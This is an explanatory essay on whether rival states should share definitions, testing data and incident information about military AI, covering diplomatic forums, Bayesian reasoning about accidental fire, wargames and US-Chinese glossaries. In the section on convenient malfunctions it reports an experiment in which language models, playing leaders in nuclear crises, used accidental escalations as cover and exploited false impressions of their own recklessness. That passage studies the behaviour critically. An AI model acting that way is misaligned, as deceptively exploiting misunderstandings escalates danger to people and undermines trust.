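# Sharing Knowledge About Military AI Between Rivals: Definitions, Testing, Incidents and the Risk of Helping an Adversary

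## Background: what rivals might tell each other about military AI

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use to recognise targets, advise commanders, steer uncrewed vehicles and watch for signs of attack. Rival states now build it, and for some years diplomats, officers and researchers have discussed whether rivals should tell each other what they mean by a safe system, how they test one, who commands it, and what went wrong when one failed. The discussion involves two questions, whether a state becomes safer when its rival understands its military AI, and whether it becomes safer when it helps the rival understand AI safety. The answers can differ. For example, a navy might gladly explain how its robot boats will behave near a foreign warship but refuse to explain how its engineers made them reliable.

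### What there is to tell

Military uses of AI have little in common beyond the software. Target-recognition programs pick out likely targets from images and other data. US forces used one, the Maven Smart System, to help identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Decision-support systems recommend courses of action to commanders. Uncrewed aircraft and boats patrol disputed areas, and the more autonomous ones can continue a mission after losing the radio link to their operators. Early-warning software searches data on a rival's movements for signs of a coming attack.

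Autonomous weapons get most of the public attention, but they overlap only partly with these uses. US policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention; other states define it differently. Such a weapon need not contain AI, and a remotely operated drone may leave every decision about force to its human operator, as the Turkish broadcaster A News explains in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). When states met in Geneva in June 2026 to discuss "AI in the military domain", they began by discussing what the phrase means, participants recalled in Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026).

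A foreign analyst can track a test launch to learn how far a missile flies, or estimate its range from its size and fuel. But two drones from the same production line look alike even if one will return fire and the other will turn for home, because the difference is in their software. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre make this point in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. A fighter pilot, they note, can tip a wing to show the missiles under it, but a machine's programming has no such outward sign unless its owner adds one. Even the crews who operate automated systems have sometimes misunderstood what those systems would do. A rival can spy, or draw conclusions from how a drone behaves, but it can know openly and in advance how the drone will act only if the owner tells it.

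The owner could tell a rival technical or organisational facts about the system. Technical facts cover what the system is, how its makers built and tested it, how well it performs and how it fails. For example, a recognition program might mistake farm trucks for missile launchers when snow covers them. Organisational facts cover who authorises, operates, supervises and can stop the system, and under which rules, such as a rule that only a ship's captain may permit a robot boat to fire. After a shooting, knowing how the system fails helps a rival judge whether the machine made a mistake, while knowing who can authorise fire helps it judge whether anyone meant the shot. Engineers can often use technical facts to build or defeat a system. Organisational facts are harder to build anything from, although a rival could still benefit from learning how long an approval takes.

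### Confidence-building measures

Diplomats call steps of this sort confidence-building measures. States take them, usually voluntarily, to reduce each other's uncertainty about military activity. A state can take such a measure alone or agree on it with one or more others. Ioana Puscas of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research gives the history in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The practice is centuries old, but the term entered diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to voluntarily exchange information about major military activities, give notice of them and let observers watch. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had a hotline between their leaders (1963) and the Incidents at Sea Agreement on naval conduct (1972). The Vienna Document of 1990 later provided for on-site inspections.

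Horowitz and Scharre tried to carry the idea over to military AI. They start from two sources of danger. One is the technology: systems that do well in the laboratory and then fail badly when conditions change, a description that fits narrow recognition software better than the general-purpose models that have appeared since. The other is the mission. In nuclear operations above all, a single error could cost so much that even software which works as intended raises worries. They then borrow a classification from Marie-France Desjardins, who wrote a book on confidence-building measures in the 1990s and divides them into four kinds. Most of their own proposals fit into it:

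- **Information-sharing and communication.** Militaries could state their principles, talk to each other, publish how they test AI and support joint civilian research on AI safety.
- **Inspections and observers.** The proposals for AI contain next to nothing here, which is no surprise, since an inspector who walks round a drone cannot see its programming.
- **"Rules of the road" for military operations.** States could agree how autonomous craft should behave when they meet foreign forces, and could mark the craft with paint, lights or radio signals to show their degree of autonomy.
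- **Limits on readiness and operations.** States could close certain areas to autonomous systems. Nuclear powers could promise that a human will decide on every launch, and that no uncrewed bomber or submarine will carry nuclear weapons.

Arms control and confidence-building measures are different in principle, but they can overlap. In an arms control agreement, states give up researching, making, fielding or using some weapon, or some feature or application of it. A confidence-building measure mostly leaves arsenals as they are and changes what the other side knows or expects. A state that promises never to put nuclear weapons on an uncrewed bomber has given up a capability, which is arms control by Horowitz and Scharre's own definition, yet they list the promise as a confidence-building measure. As far as Horowitz and Scharre knew, no nuclear power had deployed such a bomber, so signatories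 would give up little for now.

The difference also matters politically. Puscas reports that governments with opposing aims for autonomous weapons all publicly support confidence-building measures. Pakistan, which wants a treaty, holds that the measures complement binding rules but cannot replace them. Britain has argued that a treaty alone would not be enough to reduce risk, and that states would need the measures even if they had one.

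The record of agreements between rivals does not justify great confidence in them. China and India had a series of agreements about their disputed Himalayan border, but their soldiers still fought there in 2020. The soldiers mostly avoided using firearms, as the agreements required, and Horowitz and Scharre think this probably held down the number of deaths.

### Four channels

A state can pass facts to a rival in four main ways, and each has its own price.

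A state can publish principles for its military AI without a partner. The US Defense Department did so in 2020, when it adopted five. One of them, "governable", requires that people be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in ways they did not intend. Officials inside the ministry can cite the principles when they ask for more testing. Rivals may not believe the state, though, and if its conduct plainly contradicts the principles, it can damage the norm as well as its own credibility. A later government may also lose interest. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026).

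Experts from rival countries can discuss military AI in Track II dialogues, where they do not represent their governments. They can therefore try out ideas without committing anyone, but they cannot settle anything on their governments' behalf. Some of them later enter government and take the ideas with them.

Direct talks between officers of rival militaries are suited to precise questions, such as what a particular vehicle will do in a particular strait next week. The talks are private, which lowers the pressure to look tough, and each side can follow up on the other's answers. Horowitz and Scharre note that such talks are hardest to hold when trust is low, which is when both sides need them most. They found some interest on the Chinese side. In February 2020, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, publicly argued for US-Chinese measures that would cover military AI.

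Finally, many states can meet in a multilateral forum, which is the way to reach common terms and expectations among more than two countries. This is slow, and where a forum decides by consensus, one government can block any agreement.

### The forums at the end of 2026

Four forums matter most here, and all are in difficulty. One is the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands began in The Hague in 2023 to bring governments together with companies and researchers. The organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. More than 60 countries endorsed the result of the Seoul summit in 2024, but China did not, mainly because of a passage on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, Just Security reports. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating states signed the final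 document, and both the United States and China declined, according to *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (Pandey, 2026). A later list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45 names. The signatories recognise a need for "enhanced shared understandings of risks", but they call for information-sharing only where it is consistent with national security (REAIM, 2026). A Dutch minister described the governments' position as a "prisoner's dilemma", a situation in which all would gain from restraint but each fears being the only one to show it. The next summit will take place in Nairobi on 14 and 15 April 2027, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026).

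At the Hague summit, the United States launched its own initiative, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Its supporters commit, among other things, to using military AI within a responsible human chain of command. By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed it, as Vergun wrote in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. They held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, but the process stopped in 2025, after the US administration changed.

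The UN General Assembly voted 167 to 5 in December 2025 to hold informal exchanges on military AI, with the United States and Russia opposed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China voted in favour. The exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. They agreed only on a general wish to keep talking, Klare reports. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that most states wanted a permanent UN process, and that several thought it should concentrate on specific topics such as confidence-building measures. In October the United States told the Assembly's disarmament committee that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence",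 according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* (2026).

Of the four forums, the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons has got furthest. It works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, and in 2026 it agreed on elements of a possible instrument. The convention's Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave the group two more years to develop that instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). More than 100 states had wanted a treaty. Russia held up the talks, and the United States did not support binding rules, according to press reports relayed by the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua in *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). This is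 the only one of the four forums in which the United States and Russia both take an active part, but it covers autonomous weapons, so early warning, decision support and targeting aids such as Maven fall largely outside it.

### The case for sharing and the case against

Those who favour sharing argue that rivals have a common interest in avoiding a war that neither chose. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft fires on a foreign patrol. The patrol's government has to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether a leader ordered the shot, a local commander did, or the software did something no one intended. It is more likely to decide correctly if it already knows the rules the aircraft operates under and how it tends to fail. Supporters also argue for helping a rival make its systems safer, because a faulty one can start the same crisis and kill the same soldiers. Militaries may also cut testing short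 because each expects the others to do so, a pattern that Horowitz and Scharre call a "race to the bottom" on safety. A government with good reason to think its rival tests properly feels less pressure to cut its own testing short.

One argument against sharing knowledge about military AI is that it could help an adversary build better weapons. Horowitz and Scharre, who broadly favour sharing, acknowledge that a successful effort to spread good testing could leave adversaries with more effective AI. They see the same problem in civilian research on AI safety, because the knowledge is general and armies can use it too. A description of how a system fails can also show an enemy how to make it fail. Rivals may also lie. Any state can mark a drone as "under human control", and outsiders cannot read the code to check, so a candid government may receive false information in return for accurate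 information. If it also holds back its own programmes because it trusts a code of conduct, it is vulnerable when the other side cheats. Horowitz and Scharre expect this to worry democracies in particular, because they more often keep their agreements. A state could reduce the risk, though not remove it, by publishing only an outline of its testing procedures and withholding the technical detail. Horowitz and Scharre leave governments to weigh whether a reliable enemy weapon is more dangerous than an accident-prone one.

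## How not knowing a rival's systems leads to misreading them

Suppose one state's uncrewed patrol boat fires on another state's crewed patrol boat in waters both claim. The crew reports to headquarters, which reports to the ministry, and within an hour or so someone has to recommend a reply. By then, officials must have established what happened and formed a view of why. They can make a mistake at every stage, and they would need a different fact to avoid each one.

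### From the shot to the reply

Headquarters works from an account of the event that may already be wrong. A crew that has never met this type of boat does not know how it normally behaves. A sharp turn towards them before the shot could have been an attack run or just the boat's software avoiding driftwood. Even without a shot, an autonomous craft that strays across a border can inflame tensions, as CNAS points out. The observer's own software can also add errors, and a rival's candour about its own machines does little to prevent those. According to the online magazine War on the Rocks (2026), a false intelligence report written by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, while US forces were fighting Iran.

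Officials then ask why the boat fired. Someone may have ordered it to, or it may have malfunctioned, for example by mistaking a fishing rod for a rifle. A third possibility, which is easy to overlook, is that it worked as programmed in a situation its programmers had not foreseen. CNAS notes that commanders cannot anticipate everything their forces will meet, so a machine can follow its instructions and still do something its commander would have forbidden. A lieutenant with orders to defend the nation's waters without starting a war can work out what to do about a foreign boat that drifts over the line with a dead engine, whereas a boat that runs on fixed rules applies them regardless. Newer general-purpose models can interpret a loose order, but a foreign crew finds their behavior even harder to predict.

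Officials need both organisational and technical facts to tell these causes apart, and having only one kind can mislead them. Keating (2026), a journalist at Vox, unintentionally illustrates this in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, an account of a wargame at Stanford's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025. The players took the part of China's military leadership in a stand-off over Taiwan. They switched on an AI system that coordinated their ships' defences, but insisted that a human give the final order before it fired. It malfunctioned anyway and killed a number of US soldiers. If China had disclosed only that a human had to give the order, an American analyst would have inferred that a human had given it, and mistaken the accident for an attack.

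The right reply depends on why the boat fired. If the attack was ordered, it calls for a reply that will deter another. If the boat malfunctioned, the sensible demand is that its owner withdraw it. If it fired as programmed, it will do so again in the same circumstances, so the patrol's best immediate step is to avoid them. Officials also need to know whether the owner can still send the boat orders. A boat that has lost its radio link may keep shooting after its own government has decided to stop, and a second shot after an apology looks like bad faith to the other side. CNAS cites the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in January 1815 because they had not yet heard of the peace treaty.

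Officials could find out some of this by asking, if they had time. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that military AI may shorten the time for decisions in a crisis even when it is not used in nuclear weapons systems. The less time officials have, the more they rely on what they knew beforehand. Their reply then starts the same process on the other side. Both governments may be reasoning well from what they know, but if the government that owns the boat knows that the shot was an accident, it will see the retaliation as unprovoked.

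### How much one number can matter

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much one missing fact can distort an observer's judgment about why a boat fired. Suppose, using invented figures, that an ordered attack occurs in 1 of every 1,000 encounters of this kind, and that the observer believes the boat fires unintentionally, through a malfunction or an ill-suited program, in 1 of every 10,000. In a million encounters, the observer would expect 1,000 ordered attacks and 100 unintended ones. When a shot comes, the observer should therefore put the probability that it was ordered at about 91% (1,000 out of 1,100).

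Now suppose that the owner had earlier supplied credible data that put unintended firing at 1 in 500. A million encounters would produce 2,000 unintended shots alongside the same 1,000 ordered ones, and the probability drops to about 33%. In general, if *a* is the rate of ordered attacks and *u* the rate of unintended firing,

P(ordered, given a shot) = *a* / (*a* + *u*).

| Believed rate of unintended firing | Probability that the shot was ordered |
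|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 500 | 33% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |

The shot and the rival's hostility are the same in every row. The rows differ only in how often the observer believes the machine misfires, which the observer has to guess without data. An observer who admires the rival's engineers will assume that misfires are rare and mistake accidental shots for deliberate signals.

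It helps to know how the boat fails as well as how often. Suppose it fired one burst into empty water, and such bursts are five times as common among unintended firings as among ordered attacks. Bayes' rule then cuts the odds that the firing was ordered to a fifth of their earlier value. Odds of 10 to 1 become 2 to 1, or 67%, and odds of 1 to 2 become 1 to 10, or about 9%. An observer is unlikely to learn that factor of five except from the people who tested the boat.

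Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*. They recommend that states exchange the results of tests on large language models, including known weaknesses. If one of those weaknesses later causes an incident, rivals may more readily believe the owner's claim that its system malfunctioned, because the owner had already disclosed the weakness.

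A lower probability that an attack was ordered does not always soften a government's response. If the government thinks ignoring a real attack is as bad as punishing an accident, it should retaliate when the probability is above 50%, so the owner's data would change its decision. But if it thinks ignoring a real attack is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%, and it retaliates at 33% just as it would at 91%. Grief and politics can lower the threshold further. In the script of the game Keating played, American politicians and media soon called for payback.

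### The convenient malfunction

A state could also exploit this arithmetic by overstating its error rate. A state whose boats misfire once in 10,000 encounters could announce a rate of 1 in 500. If its rival believes the figure, the state can order an attack, blame the software and leave the rival thinking the shot was probably an accident.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 for ordered attacks depends on what the rival's leaders choose to do, and a ready excuse makes attacking less risky for them. An observer that suspects this should raise the figure. If it came to believe that leaders ordered attacks in 1 encounter in 50, it would again put the probability that an attack was ordered at 91%, even with the new failure data. An honest state would then have gained nothing by disclosing its failures, because a dishonest one might use the same excuse for a deliberate attack.

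The observer can check the claim against the record. If the boats really misfired once in 500 encounters, there would still be about a 14% chance of seeing no stray shots in 1,000 encounters, but less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of seeing none in 5,000. A big enough lie would therefore be exposed eventually. But few navies will have logged 5,000 encounters with one type of foreign boat, and the count has to restart after every software update.

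Lying about failures can also hurt the liar. A navy that advertises its boats as erratic will face demands to keep them in port, and its own sailors may not want to work near them. Yet a reputation for recklessness can be useful. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The simulation occasionally replaced a leader's chosen action with a more aggressive one and revealed the accident only to that leader. This happened at least once in 86% of the games. The models sometimes exploited the misunderstanding instead of trying to clear it up. Claude wrote that its accident "may actually provide cover" for deliberate nuclear posturing, and Gemini planned to use the impression that it was more prone to risk than it was. These players let a real accident pass for resolve, which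 is the reverse of passing off a deliberate act as an accident. A state that expected to gain this way would have a reason to keep its failure rates secret.

Payne's games are a poor guide to how often such models would choose war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum GreaterWrong, points out that the games' accidents could only make matters worse. They affected 5 to 15% of nuclear-level actions and directly caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, and their AI players at first avoided war. These problems don't affect the narrower observation about cover, which comes from the models' written reasoning. But Payne's games cannot show whether disclosure would have calmed anyone, because the players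 were not human and never learned which of their opponents' moves were accidents.

### Misjudged strength

States can also misread each other without any incident. War is costly, so there should be some way to divide whatever two states are disputing that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to find one.

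Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a strait worth 100 to each, and each would lose 5 by fighting, whoever wins. If both think A has a 60% chance of winning, A expects 55 from war and B expects 35, so both would prefer any deal that gives A between 55 and 65. Now suppose B has a new fleet of autonomous drones and believes it has a 60% chance of winning, while A still thinks its own chance is 60%. Each now wants at least 55, but the strait is worth only 100, so no deal will satisfy both.

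Fearon did not think that a simple difference of opinion alone could explain this, because sensible leaders could share their reasoning until they agreed. But each side knows things the other does not and has reasons to misrepresent them. It can get better terms by seeming stronger than it is, and it may also have to hide a real strength that the enemy could prepare for. One of Fearon's examples is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. The Russians expected an easy victory, while Japanese planners privately thought their own chances were about even. The Japanese could not have explained their estimate without revealing how they meant to fight.

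A rival cannot inspect software from outside, which makes this problem harder. CNAS expects that the shift towards software could make relative strength more difficult to judge, though it says AI used for intelligence might instead make armies easier to assess. Shoker and colleagues add that, without test results, states can exaggerate or play down what their AI can do.

Even an honest state may be wrong about its own systems. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a cycle in which people first expect too much of a new technology and later trust it too little. A state in the early phase that sincerely told its rival how good its drones were would overstate what they can do.

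Fearon's argument also shows why the boat's owner might hesitate to share its error rate. Admitting to one unintended shot in every 500 encounters makes a future accident easier to explain, but it also reveals that the fleet is less dependable than it looked, and the rival may ask for more of the strait. Sharing information does not solve every problem of this kind. Fearon separately argued that wars can happen because a state that expects to become stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. If B's drones will be twice as good in two years, accurate data about today's drones will not reassure A and might encourage it to fight now.

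### Cutting corners out of fear

Not knowing how a rival tests its systems can also feed the "race to the bottom" on safety, because each side takes the other's hurry as a reason to hurry more. According to CNAS, the pressure is greatest just before and during wars, when militaries must weigh the risk of fielding an unproven system against lives already at stake. Competition may have hastened the use of poison gas in the First World War. In the Second World War, Germany diverted money from proven weapons to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war.

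Whether information would stop this race depends on what each side wants, as formal models of technology races show in detail. If each military would be content to test thoroughly as long as the other did too, proof that the other is testing removes the reason to hurry. But if each would gain by fielding first even when the other tested properly, they face a true prisoner's dilemma, the comparison the Dutch minister drew in A Coruña. Proof of the rival's good conduct does not help in that case, and may do harm by showing that there is a lead to be had. A state that finds out its rival really is cutting corners will also be under more pressure to hurry than when it only suspected this.

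Horowitz, who co-wrote the CNAS report, has since argued against expecting a reckless race. Militaries want systems that work, he reasons, and systems with large safety flaws do not work well. He writes that in the United States, the fear that AI in critical systems will be hard to validate is itself a major obstacle to adopting it. His argument is strongest for nuclear command, where leaders badly want to keep control, and weaker for patrol boats. A boat that performs well in the kind of war its navy tested it for can still misjudge a fishing fleet in peacetime, and a navy in a hurry will probably run the wartime tests first.

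### When openness helps and when it does not

More openness may not help, even when it is honest. *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord, 1999) examined historical crises and concluded that transparency often made them worse. An open society produces a lot of information, much of it noise. Foreign observers hear ministers, generals, the opposition and the newspapers all at once, and can pick out whatever fits their existing suspicions. The press also tends to give more room to threats than to quiet concessions, and leaders who negotiate in public find it harder to compromise.

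Finel and Lord were writing about open political systems, which are very different from one navy giving another a table of failure rates. But the rival would also hear other claims about the boats in the table. In the same week, an admiral might tell parliament that the boats are ready for battle, and their manufacturer might tell investors that they never miss. A suspicious rival could ignore the table and believe the admiral. Confidential talks would remove some of these conflicting claims, but they would not reduce the rival's suspicions.

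In *Promoting Peace with Information* (2007), Dan Lindley examined when information reduces tension. He studied the Concert of Europe, the system of great-power diplomacy that grew out of the Napoleonic wars, and four UN peacekeeping operations, in Cyprus, the Golan Heights, Namibia and Cambodia. Information helped most where peacekeepers could correct false beliefs that people were acting on. In Namibia and Cambodia, for instance, UN staff countered rumours before elections. Israel and Syria were already watching each other on the Golan Heights, so UN inspections gave them less new information. In the Concert, clearer information did not always work by reassuring people. During the quarrel over Poland and Saxony in 1814 and 1815, Russia and Prussia settled for less than they had demanded after Britain, Austria and France allied against them and word of the alliance got out.

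The patrol boat resembles Lindley's favourable cases in that a false belief about the machine drives the danger, but it differs in who has to correct that belief. The UN could correct rumours in Cambodia because it was not one of the Cambodian parties. A navy that says its own boat malfunctioned is the party under suspicion, so its rival may not believe it.

### What experiments have found

Horowitz wrote in the spring of 2026 that there was not yet enough empirical evidence to judge how AI affects stability between nuclear powers. Experiments have provided a little evidence, but none of those below compares the behavior of players who are given a rival's safety data with that of players who are not.

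*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the closest thing to such a test, a wargame held in early 2023. Its 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security, led the fictional Green State, whose ally had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Both Green and Purple had nuclear weapons. The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except that one group received an estimate of how far Purple had adopted AI and the other was told only that the extent was unknown. Purple followed a script that escalated from a crisis to limited missile strikes and then to a broad conventional attack that hit Green's early-warning radars and airfields.

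On most measures the two groups did not differ significantly. They mixed diplomacy, economic pressure and force in much the same way, and they judged the risk of nuclear escalation about equally high. In the opening round the informed players chose the mildest type of action 10 times and the uninformed players 4 times. The uninformed players preferred mid-level moves, which made up 60% of their choices, compared with 36% for the informed players. CSIS interprets this as an attempt to find out what they were facing. The uninformed players also said they wanted both sides to understand each other's AI better. A statistically significant difference in escalation appeared only in the third round, when the uninformed players hit back harder with conventional weapons because they thought a heavy blow might stop the fighting from growing.

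This evidence is suggestive but weak. With 29 people and several comparisons, one significant result could easily be chance, and the players discussed the crisis in groups, so their choices were not independent. The informed group also learned that the two sides' AI was about equal, and perhaps the equality calmed them rather than the knowledge itself. Finally, their information came from their own intelligence services. If it had come from Purple, they would have had to decide whether to believe it.

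Another experiment shows how differently people estimate the chance of an accident when they have no data. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, asked British members of parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia. In the scenario, Russia warned NATO countries not to help, and each respondent read one of three randomly assigned versions of the warning: an ambiguous threat, an explicit nuclear threat, or an explicit threat that an automated launch system would carry out. Members of the public thought accidental nuclear use significantly more likely when the threat involved automation, but members of parliament did not. In the patrol boat example, voters and politicians would put different values on *u*, and a government that believed a shot was an attack might face a public that believed it was a glitch, or the other way round.

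There was also some evidence, though not consistent across the samples, that automation made the threats more credible or more effective. If so, a state might gain by exaggerating how little control it has over its weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz expect that some states may be tempted to do this, though they do not recommend it.

Several other experiments examine how people respond to an incident. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) put 107 national security experts through a simulated crisis in which a US AI weapon, set to fire automatically, misfires and causes Chinese casualties. The experiment varied how China reacted, but not what China knew about the weapon. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Lin-Greenberg had national security professionals respond to the shooting down of either a drone or a crewed aircraft, and argues that drones limit escalation in ways that crewed aircraft cannot. That restraint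 may not hold when an uncrewed boat kills another country's sailors.

The most direct evidence on malfunction as an excuse comes from a study that did not involve AI. In *Does plausible deniability work?*, Pischedda and Cheon (2023) described an explosion that Russia had probably caused, although an accident remained possible. They randomly varied whether Russia claimed responsibility or denied it. The risk of escalation did not differ significantly between the two versions. However, a bare denial is easy to make, and the experiment did not vary whether Russia had any evidence to support it.

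## Agreeing what the words mean

A navy that has to explain a stray shot from a boat will probably use the word "control", perhaps to say that people had the boat under control throughout, or that they had lost control of it. If the rival navy means something different by the word, an honest explanation can mislead it as badly as a false one. Definitions are also among the safest things for rivals to share, because nobody can use them to build a weapon.

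### Two glossaries instead of one

The most developed attempt to compare definitions comes from a Track II dialogue between American and Chinese experts, which the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run since October 2019. *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a Brookings transcript of a public discussion, includes several participants' recollections of the dialogue's early years. Each side began by circulating memos, including some on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought these were among the most useful because they made it harder to argue that the other side did not understand the dangers and that safeguards were therefore pointless.

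The participants soon found that they lacked shared definitions of the main terms, so they set up a working group on terminology, and each team wrote its own glossary. According to Brookings (2024), the aim was for each side to understand precisely what the other meant. Dong Ting of CISS said that when the group discussed "meaningful human control", it was also mapping how each country's technical traditions, security culture and sense of risk shaped its understanding of AI. A negotiated definition could have hidden those differences.

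Some terms also have no exact counterpart in the other language. In Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese team offers "command relationship" as the nearest match for "chain of command". A "decision point" in US doctrine is a place and time at which a commander expects to make a key decision. The closest Chinese concept the team could find was "decision-making".

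The two sides published their first glossaries in August 2024. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that they met in Munich in February 2025, proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and each defined nine of them. Both sets of definitions came out in March. One of the nine American terms, "out of control AI-powered military crisis", covers a situation in which governments cannot tell whether a rival's escalation is intentional, as with the patrol boat. In January 2026 each side added one more term, "loss of control".

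None of these definitions is official. The American team borrowed from government publications where it could, but Brookings warns that official policy will supersede the team's wording. The Chinese team drew on a military dictionary, national technical standards and a Chinese paper to the UN. Its members included a professor at the National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels. A foreign official can therefore treat the glossaries as well-informed guides to what the other government probably means, but cannot hold that government to them.

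### One drone, several definitions

The table gives three of the entries in shortened form.

| Term | US glossary | Chinese glossary |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator could override it. | No single definition. "Unacceptable" weapons are lethal, operate without human control for the whole mission, offer no way to stop them, kill regardless of target, and learn in ways that exceed human prediction. "Acceptable" ones stay under human control and allow people to intervene at any time. |
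| Meaningful human control | People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon and know enough to ensure that its use is lawful. The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, ensure effective control. | People confirm the machine's work at critical points, such as verifying the target and before the strike. |
| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee the system. | The system does not operate in line with the objectives people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. |

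The American definition of an autonomous weapon comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Chinese categories come from a 2022 paper to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, in which China proposed banning the unacceptable weapons and regulating the acceptable ones. In a 2018 paper to the same group, China had listed much the same five traits as characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons in general. The 2022 paper applies them only to the weapons China would ban.

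The Harpy, an Israeli drone that dates from around 1990, shows how much the definitions differ. Its crew sends it to an area to search for enemy radars and destroy them, but doesn't choose a particular radar, so the drone selects and engages its own targets. That arguably makes it autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). It would be only semi-autonomous if "any radar in this valley" counted as a "specific target group" chosen by the crew, but the Pentagon's own examples of such groups, like a particular formation of enemy tanks, are much narrower.

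The Harpy meets some of China's five tests for an unacceptable weapon. It carries enough explosive to kill people, and nobody steers it after launch, although a person chose where to send it. If it has no radio link, nobody can call it back. But it attacks only radars, so it does not kill regardless of target, and it does not learn. The natural reading of the Chinese text is that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five traits, so the Harpy falls outside that category. A Harpy without a link also falls outside the acceptable category, which requires that people be able to intervene at any time.

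Suppose China promised never to field "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and US officials took this to cover everything the Pentagon calls autonomous. They would think China had broken its promise the first time a Chinese patrol boat fired without an operator's approval. But under its own definition, China would have kept the promise if the boat had a working off switch or its software did not learn.

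Both approaches have critics. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) report the complaint that the American definition is broad enough to include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. They also object to thresholds such as full autonomy or learning beyond human expectations, because these exclude most weapons already in use. They would instead require extra oversight for any system that depends on machine learning, with its characteristic failures, and contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if it only gives advice. This definition would cover Maven, the US targeting aid, but not the Harpy, which follows simple tracking rules.

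Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can also depend on its owner's orders. The Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself, and the company has marketed it as needing only a supervisor. But in 2023 Anduril's chief executive said an operator still had to approve each attack. Just Security concludes that a weapon is autonomous partly because someone chooses to let it act alone. A rival who hears that a fleet is "semi-autonomous" may therefore learn only about its current orders, which its commanders could quickly change.

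### What the human has to do

The Chinese glossary's definition of meaningful human control is stricter than the American one in one respect. Suppose a commander knows which radars are in a valley, has a well-tested Harpy and has trained with it. The decision to launch could satisfy the American definition, but it would not satisfy the Chinese one because nobody confirms the target before the strike.

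Suppose an operator has to approve a hundred targets on a screen, with three seconds for each and no way to check why the software chose them. The system passes a literal reading of the Chinese test because a person confirms every strike, although the Chinese team might object that the operator is merely deferring to the machine. The system fails the American test because the operator does not know enough to judge whether each strike is lawful.

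Neither military is bound to use either definition. US policy uses a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Chinese team notes that "meaningful human control" is a scholarly concept, not an official military term.

The term "loss of control" could cause more trouble in a crisis. Suppose the patrol boat mistakes a fishing rod for a rifle and fires, and its operators switch it off a second later. They lost control by the Chinese definition, because the boat did not do what they intended, but not by the American one, because they could still direct it. If the boat were Chinese and Beijing announced a loss of control, American officials might think China could no longer direct its fleet. If the boat were American and Washington truthfully denied any loss of control, Chinese officials might conclude that someone had ordered the shot.

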